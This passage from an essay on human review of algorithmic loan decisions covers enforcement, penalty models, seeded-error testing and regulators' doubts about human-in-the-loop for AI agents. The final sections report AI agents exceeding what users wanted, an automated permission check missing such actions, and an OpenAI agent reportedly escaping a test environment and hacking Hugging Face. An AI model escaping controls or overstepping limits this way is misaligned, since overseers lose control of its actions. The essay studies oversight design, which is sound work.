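Someone who does find out still has to prove the case. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. British equality law already shifts the burden once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But a refused applicant sees only her own result, while the pattern that might suggest discrimination is in the lender's files on the other 2,999.

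The lender may lack evidence too. If an inspector asked why the model gave so much weight to missed payments, only the provider could answer. The committee objects that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find risks or prevent harm. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them.

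EU law is somewhat better on this point. The 2026 amendment added fines for companies that fail to share information with a firm that builds their system or components into its own high-risk system. A national authority that can't get information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. An ordinary deployer has no comparable power, so the lender's contract should guarantee access to test results.

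Authorities also need staff. Member states had to name the bodies that enforce the AI Act by August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked in the summer of 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had final entries for only five countries and provisional ones for three more. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the equality regulator's budget has stayed at 17.1 million pounds since 2012, which the regulator's chair described as equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. Computer Weekly also reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none is dedicated to it.

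Even a well-staffed authority would have trouble saying what effective oversight requires. European standards bodies are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The standards are late, and the recitals to the Council of the EU's text of the amending regulation mention the delay among the problems with putting the Act into practice. Without a standard, the provider, the lender and the inspector may each have a different idea of how much time or training a reviewer needs.

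The parliamentary committee recommends a dedicated AI law and a single regulator for Britain. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee also states that a "human in the loop" is not by itself meaningful involvement. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

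Prior approval would help guard against a badly built model. It would do less to prevent nominal oversight, because after approval the lender decides how many officers to employ and can cut their hours at any time.

### A formal model of penalties for failed oversight

Bauer's paper examines another way to enforce oversight, through penalty clauses in contracts. Suppose the lender pays an outside firm to review its refusals. It can't tell from a stack of confirmed refusals whether the firm's staff read the files. The firm could reassure it by promising to pay a sum, L, whenever a review fails and the lender can prove it. To cover the lender's losses on average, the promise has to satisfy

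L ≥ v / θ,

where v is the loss and θ the chance of proving the failure. If a failed review costs 10,000 euros and the lender can prove half of the failures, the firm has to promise 20,000, or twice the loss. A firm with capable reviewers can afford this because it rarely has to pay. A firm without them can't, so the promise separates the two.

The firm has to promise a higher multiple of the loss if the reviewers use the same AI model that produced the recommendations, because they will tend to share its mistakes and failures will be harder to prove. If this lowered the chance of proof from 50 to 40 per cent, the firm would have to promise two and a half times the loss instead of twice.

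Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that exceeds the loss. English courts have allowed one since 2015 unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if companies claimed such an interest in keeping people able to override an AI system, and makes three assumptions:

- Companies always write the largest multiple that courts might allow. A court enforces it in full if it recognises the interest, and otherwise awards only the loss.
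- A court recognises the interest only if promises of this kind would really separate capable firms from incapable ones, given the multiple that the market expects courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how hard failures are to prove, but proof is never certain, so every case needs a multiple above one.

If the market now expects a multiple of m, the multiple it will come to expect is

m′ = 1 + λF(m),

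where F(m) is the share of cases in which m is high enough to separate the firms, and λ is the most that courts would add to the loss. If everyone expects courts to award only the loss, m is 1 and F(m) is zero. Courts then see no interest to protect, and the expectation confirms itself. With Bauer's figures for England, λ is 3. Expectations above 1.77 rise towards 4, and expectations below 1.77 fall back to 1.

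A temporary loss of insurance can permanently lower the multiple of a loss that firms promise to pay. A firm can't credibly promise more than it or its insurer can pay, and some insurers began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. In one calculation, firms can temporarily cover only 1.5 times the loss. The higher multiple returns if cover is restored after one period, but not after three, because by then expectations have fallen below 1.77 times the loss.

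The mathematics is sound, and a computer has checked its core. The assumptions are much more doubtful, especially the second, which is that judges decide according to whether a market for promises works. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and chose the figures to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy, which the paper discloses. The nurse wouldn't be a party to the contract, so any payment would go to the lender.

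The first formula is useful on its own, because similar reasoning applies to fines. The lender saves 480 hours of work a month by paying one officer instead of five, or about 230,000 euros a year at 40 euros an hour. If the chance of a fine in any year is 5 per cent, the fine has to exceed 4.6 million euros before honest review becomes cheaper. A fine as large as Hamburg's would be enough only if the lender had about a 50 per cent chance of being fined each year. This calculation leaves out the lender's reputation and the cost of putting things right, but it suggests that authorities would achieve more by inspecting more often than by raising the maximum fine.

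### Checking documents or testing reviewers

Bauer assumes that a regulator is no better than a client at verifying whether people can oversee a system, and that the regulator sees only procedure, such as who was assigned and what training they had. This is true of an inspector who reads only documents. But suppose an inspector visits two lenders with the same model and caseload. One lender's officers are careful, while the other's are passive and confirm nearly everything.

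| What the inspector checks | Careful officers | Passive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Training certificates and written instructions | Complete | Complete |
| A confirmation logged before every notice | Yes | Yes |
| Paid review time per file | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Wrong refusals among 200 confirmed files | About 9 | About 20 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | About 30 | About 1 |

The lenders differ only in the last two rows. Chance could explain part of the difference between 9 and 20, so seeded cases are much clearer evidence.

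Documents are still the right place to start, because they can prove that proper review was impossible. At the lender with one officer, the payroll and log would show that he had only 2.4 minutes for each refusal. Records can also show that notices went out before anyone confirmed them, but they can't show that an officer with enough time used it well.

Under the AI Act, an equality or data protection body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if documents don't settle whether it has breached fundamental rights. An inspector could use this power to find out whether the model accepts a default with the wrong address. It is less certain that the power extends to planting such a file in the officers' queue, because the provision refers to testing the system, and the lender's officers are arguably not part of it. For that test, a better legal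 basis is probably the authority's general duty to evaluate compliance with all of the Act's obligations, which include the lender's own duty to oversee the system.

An authority with few staff could require lenders to run these tests themselves and report the results. The authority should supply some of the seeded files, because a lender that wrote all of them could make them easy. A lender that gave false results in reply to the authority's request would risk a separate fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of its turnover.

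## When case-by-case human review cannot work

An inspector may find that the lender's officers work well but that the lender would make fewer errors without them. Suppose the provider improves the model until only 30 of its 3,000 monthly refusals are wrong. The careful officers still correct 60 per cent of wrong refusals and overturn 2 per cent of correct ones. They remove 18 errors and add about 59, so the total rises from 30 to about 71.

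Catching more errors wouldn't solve this. Even if officers caught all 30, there would still be about 59 wrong decisions, because officers would wrongly overturn that many of the 2,970 correct refusals. If they catch 60 per cent of the errors, they reduce the total number of wrong decisions only if they overturn fewer than 18 correct refusals a month, or 0.6 per cent of them.

Requiring a second officer to approve each override would help more. When 300 refusals were wrong, this requirement left the lender with more errors because the second officer blocked too many good overrides. Here he would read 77 overrides. If he judged them independently and as well as the first officer, he would approve about 11 of the 18 right ones and 1 of the 59 wrong ones, leaving about 20 errors. The benefit disappears if he approves more than about 18 per cent of the wrong overrides, which is quite possible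 if he has the same training and sees the same screen as the first officer. At 40 euros an hour, the lender would also pay about 2,600 euros for each error it avoided, compared with 190 euros when careful officers reviewed the original model.

The lender may not notice that it has reached this point. If experts read 200 refusals and found two wrong ones, the true rate of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. The careful officers do more harm than good when that rate is below about 3.2 per cent, so the lender couldn't tell from this sample whether to keep them.

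### Volume, speed and forecasts nobody can check

Review can also fail when the model is much worse than this, because there are too many decisions to read. Five officers can read 3,000 refusals a month, but a lender ten times the size would need 50, and a social media platform makes far more decisions to remove posts. The EU's Digital Services Act allows software to make a platform's first decision and requires qualified staff only when a user complains. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that review this late is probably not enough to undo the harm of a wrong removal.

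Some decisions leave no time for review. A shop needs to know within seconds whether a card payment has gone through, and a customer whose payment waits 12 minutes for an officer has in effect been refused. People can set limits for the automated system or switch it off, but they can't examine each payment before the system decides.

In other cases the reviewer has time but nothing to compare the output with. An officer can check whether two addresses match, but not whether the nurse's risk of default is 60 per cent or 45. If the lender refuses her, nobody will find out whether she would have defaulted. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, then ask the same people to check the predictions. Reviewers in this position may simply trust the machine. Police in London, for example, judged matches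 from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Hiring more officers would cost money but solve the problem of volume. It would not help with a payment that clears in two seconds or a forecast that nobody can test.

### Reasons to review anyway

A lender might still want its officers to review the better model if wrong refusals do much more harm than wrong approvals. With 30 errors among the 3,000 refusals, the careful officers reduce total harm if a wrong refusal is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong approval. A ratio that high seems doubtful for a personal loan, since a borrower who can't repay suffers too, but it is more plausible for a missed cancer.

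The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer, and some don't. A welfare officer may have to judge whether a claimant's illness excuses a late form. Green distinguishes decisions that follow fixed rules from decisions that apply a standard to individual circumstances, and considers algorithms unsuitable for making the second kind. Detection and false override rates can't measure the value of this kind of judgement, because nobody can establish which decisions were errors.

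Dignity is another reason for human review. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. But a credit officer who confirms the software's refusal without speaking to the applicant hardly makes the process more respectful. If the aim is respect, phoning the applicant would achieve more than a review that adds 41 errors a month. Verfassungsblog questions the "human exceptionalism" behind EU rules, which rely on people partly because their flaws are familiar, and asks whether error rates or something else should be the benchmark.

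The strongest reason for case-by-case human review is that people can obtain facts the model lacks. The nurse, for example, knows that she never lived in Harbour Street, and an officer could ask her. Officers who ask such questions can correct more of the model's errors without overturning more of its correct decisions, but an officer can't telephone 3,000 people.

### The argument against requiring oversight

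Green's objection to oversight policies is broader than the problem of accurate models. It concerns governments, and by "human oversight" it means a person's judgement about a single output, like the credit officer's. Audits and public inquiries are outside its target. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't reliably perform the oversight that policies expect of them.
2. Requiring it makes flawed systems look safe enough to use.
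3. It moves blame from the institutions that choose a system to the people who operate it.
4. Institutions should therefore have to justify a system, and any human oversight of it, before they use it.

For the first premise, Green sorts the 41 policies into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, which encourages agencies to add a nominal reviewer. Fourteen emphasize human discretion, which can make outcomes worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. They rely on the power to override, on explanations and on reviewers' resistance to automation bias, none of which has reliably helped people catch errors.

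Some of the guidance also treats reviewers' very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no person is really deciding. Green objects that overriding a bad algorithm more often won't fix it.

The main example for the second premise is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a tool that is not allowed to change any sentences cannot improve them.

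An agency can also praise an algorithm while playing down its influence. Austria's public employment service described its system for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

### The moral crumple zone

The third premise draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, according to Elish, the nearest person absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, although a control-room light had made a stuck-open valve appear closed.

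Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies that produced the system blamed the officers, and the chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the companies had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

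Operators are sometimes at fault. Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more carefully, and the safety driver in Uber's Arizona crash had been watching television. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety arrangements, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The driver, however, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

If the refusal of the nurse's loan became a scandal, the lender's log would show which officer confirmed it, but probably not who had given him 2.4 minutes per file. The lender could make it harder to blame the wrong person by recording, next to the officer's name, who set the caseload and who approved the model.

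### How far the argument succeeds

The first premise is too strong as a general claim. Careful officers reduced the original model's errors from 300 to 174, and whether real reviewers do as well depends on rates that few organisations have measured. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He says that whether oversight can be improved is an open empirical question. Sterz and colleagues think, for much the same reason, that it is too early to give up on oversight. But the conclusion still follows from the weaker premise that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it, which the experiments on reviewers amply support.

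The second premise is harder to test. In *Loomis*, the court used human discretion to justify allowing COMPAS, a tool it had doubts about. The case can't show that the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS, because the court might have allowed it with fewer conditions.

Green adds that even excellent oversight would help legitimise systems that are unjust in themselves, such as mass surveillance by facial recognition. This is a good argument against those systems, because fewer false matches would not make the surveillance acceptable. The argument is weaker against credit scoring, where wrong refusals are a large part of what people object to. If a lender's officers corrected those refusals, the lender would deserve some of the confidence it gained.

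The proposed remedy could also end up existing in name only. A city councillor who reads an agency's report on an algorithm may depend on the agency as much as the credit officer depends on the model. Green acknowledges that robust public participation is still an open challenge.

### What the alternatives protect and cost

| Alternative | What it protects | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
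| Not using the system | People subject to uses that accuracy can't justify | Any gain in accuracy, and at the lender 5,000 hours a month to read all 10,000 applications in full, at half an hour each |
| Institutional approval and audit | Everyone the system would affect | Delay and testing; doesn't correct individual decisions |
| Institutionalised distrust | People whose reviewer is careless, biased or overworked | Extra staff and slower decisions |
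| Appeal with fresh evidence | People who know that something is wrong | Those who don't appeal, and harm before the correction |
| Automated checks that people supervise | Everyone, against errors that someone foresaw | Unforeseen errors |

Refusing to use a system is the right choice when its purpose is the problem. Otherwise, the system should be compared with what would replace it. Officers who decided all 10,000 applications themselves would also make errors, perhaps more than the improved model.

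Under Green's proposal, an agency must first show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. The more discretion a decision needs and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it can mainly decide by itself, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. The lender's improved model, which applies a written policy, arguably fits this case. If people and the algorithm will decide together, the agency must test that combination before using it, first with lay people and then with practitioners. None of the 41 policies required such a test.

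The public or an elected body then has to approve the report. Green bases this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A private lender has no council, so its board or its regulator would have to give the approval.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes keeping human reviewers but designing the institution on the assumption that they are fallible, as democracies already do with office-holders. He derives six principles from democratic theory: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competence, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. At the lender, officers might give a reason for every confirmation and keep their authority to review only while they pass seeded cases. They could decide in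 pairs and have no power to alter the threshold. Applicants could challenge a decision in court, and the lender could publish its officers' detection rates. These measures take time, and most of them wouldn't make the review of a very accurate model work. Deciding in pairs might, because requiring a second signature can block most wrong overrides.

Appeals use the officer's time better because applicants largely decide which refusals he reviews. Suppose the lender sends everyone the detailed notice and 300 people appeal, including 20 of the 30 it wrongly refused. One in 15 of the appealed refusals would then be wrong, compared with one in 100 of all refusals. At the careful officers' usual rates, one officer would correct 12 errors and introduce about 6 new ones, leaving 24. If the applicants' evidence raised his detection rate to 90 per cent and halved his false override rate, about 15 errors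 would remain.

The other ten applicants would get no help. Green objects that a right to later review puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. In the United States, for example, patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of private Medicare insurers' advance denials of treatment requests in 2023, according to the research organisation KFF. The insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82 per cent of the denials that were appealed. Those figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, and the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

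An automated check would protect the nurse even if she never appealed. The lender could have software compare the name, birth date and address on every recorded default with those on the application. Suppose this flagged 60 refusals, 15 of them wrong. An officer could read them in 12 hours, and at the usual rates he would leave about 22 errors in total. Requiring two signatures would leave slightly fewer, but would take over 600 hours. The check would find only mismatched records, though, so people would still have to sample the unflagged files to learn what it misses.

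### AI agents and the financial regulators' doubts

Officials who oversee banks have also begun to question case-by-case review. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for finance, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. On this view, checking individual outputs is inadequate, and a firm should make someone responsible for the whole process. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) had described similar complaints from firms to the Bank. Banks would save money by employing fewer reviewers, so their complaints deserve some caution.

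AI agents make the problem much worse, because a single case can involve many actions. Suppose the lender's agent takes 40 steps on each application, such as requesting records, writing to employers and calculating what the applicant can afford. That makes 400,000 steps a month. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take more than 3,300 hours. If each step independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of being right, about 18 per cent of applications will contain at least one mistake. An officer who reads only the final recommendation may not see where the mistake occurred, and recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

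In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action an AI agent takes. Breeden suggested exploring safeguards like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a market falls, and asked who is liable when an agent makes a wrong payment. Seers (2026) saw the speech as a potential change of direction, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient.

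In its draft guidance of June, the FSB also considered it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. It warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly, GMA Network reports. It said that undoing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". Stephen T, a respondent to the consultation, quotes that passage to argue that firms should have to test whether they can switch agents off. The FSB also suggested that boards might prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas, and described banks that certify an agent for use only within defined limits.

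The available evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent, and also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving individual actions to supervising the agent, which may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions they missed.

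Software can take over some of the approvals. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests, and that an automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The false alarm rate is far lower than the careful officers' 2 per cent, though checking a coding command is a different task from reviewing a loan. A check built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same problems the agent does.

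Regulators still want human oversight. The FSB's final guidance in October calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance also drops a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Reuters links policymakers' concern to incidents such as one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

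An agent that can get around a restriction might also get around an instruction to ask for permission. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record industry and academic members discussing "execution boundaries", controls that separate a language model's reasoning from the actions a system can take. Members also suggested simulated crises as an alternative to human review where it is impractical. At the lender, an execution boundary could let the agent collect documents freely but stop the mail system from sending any refusal based on a disputed default until an officer releases it.
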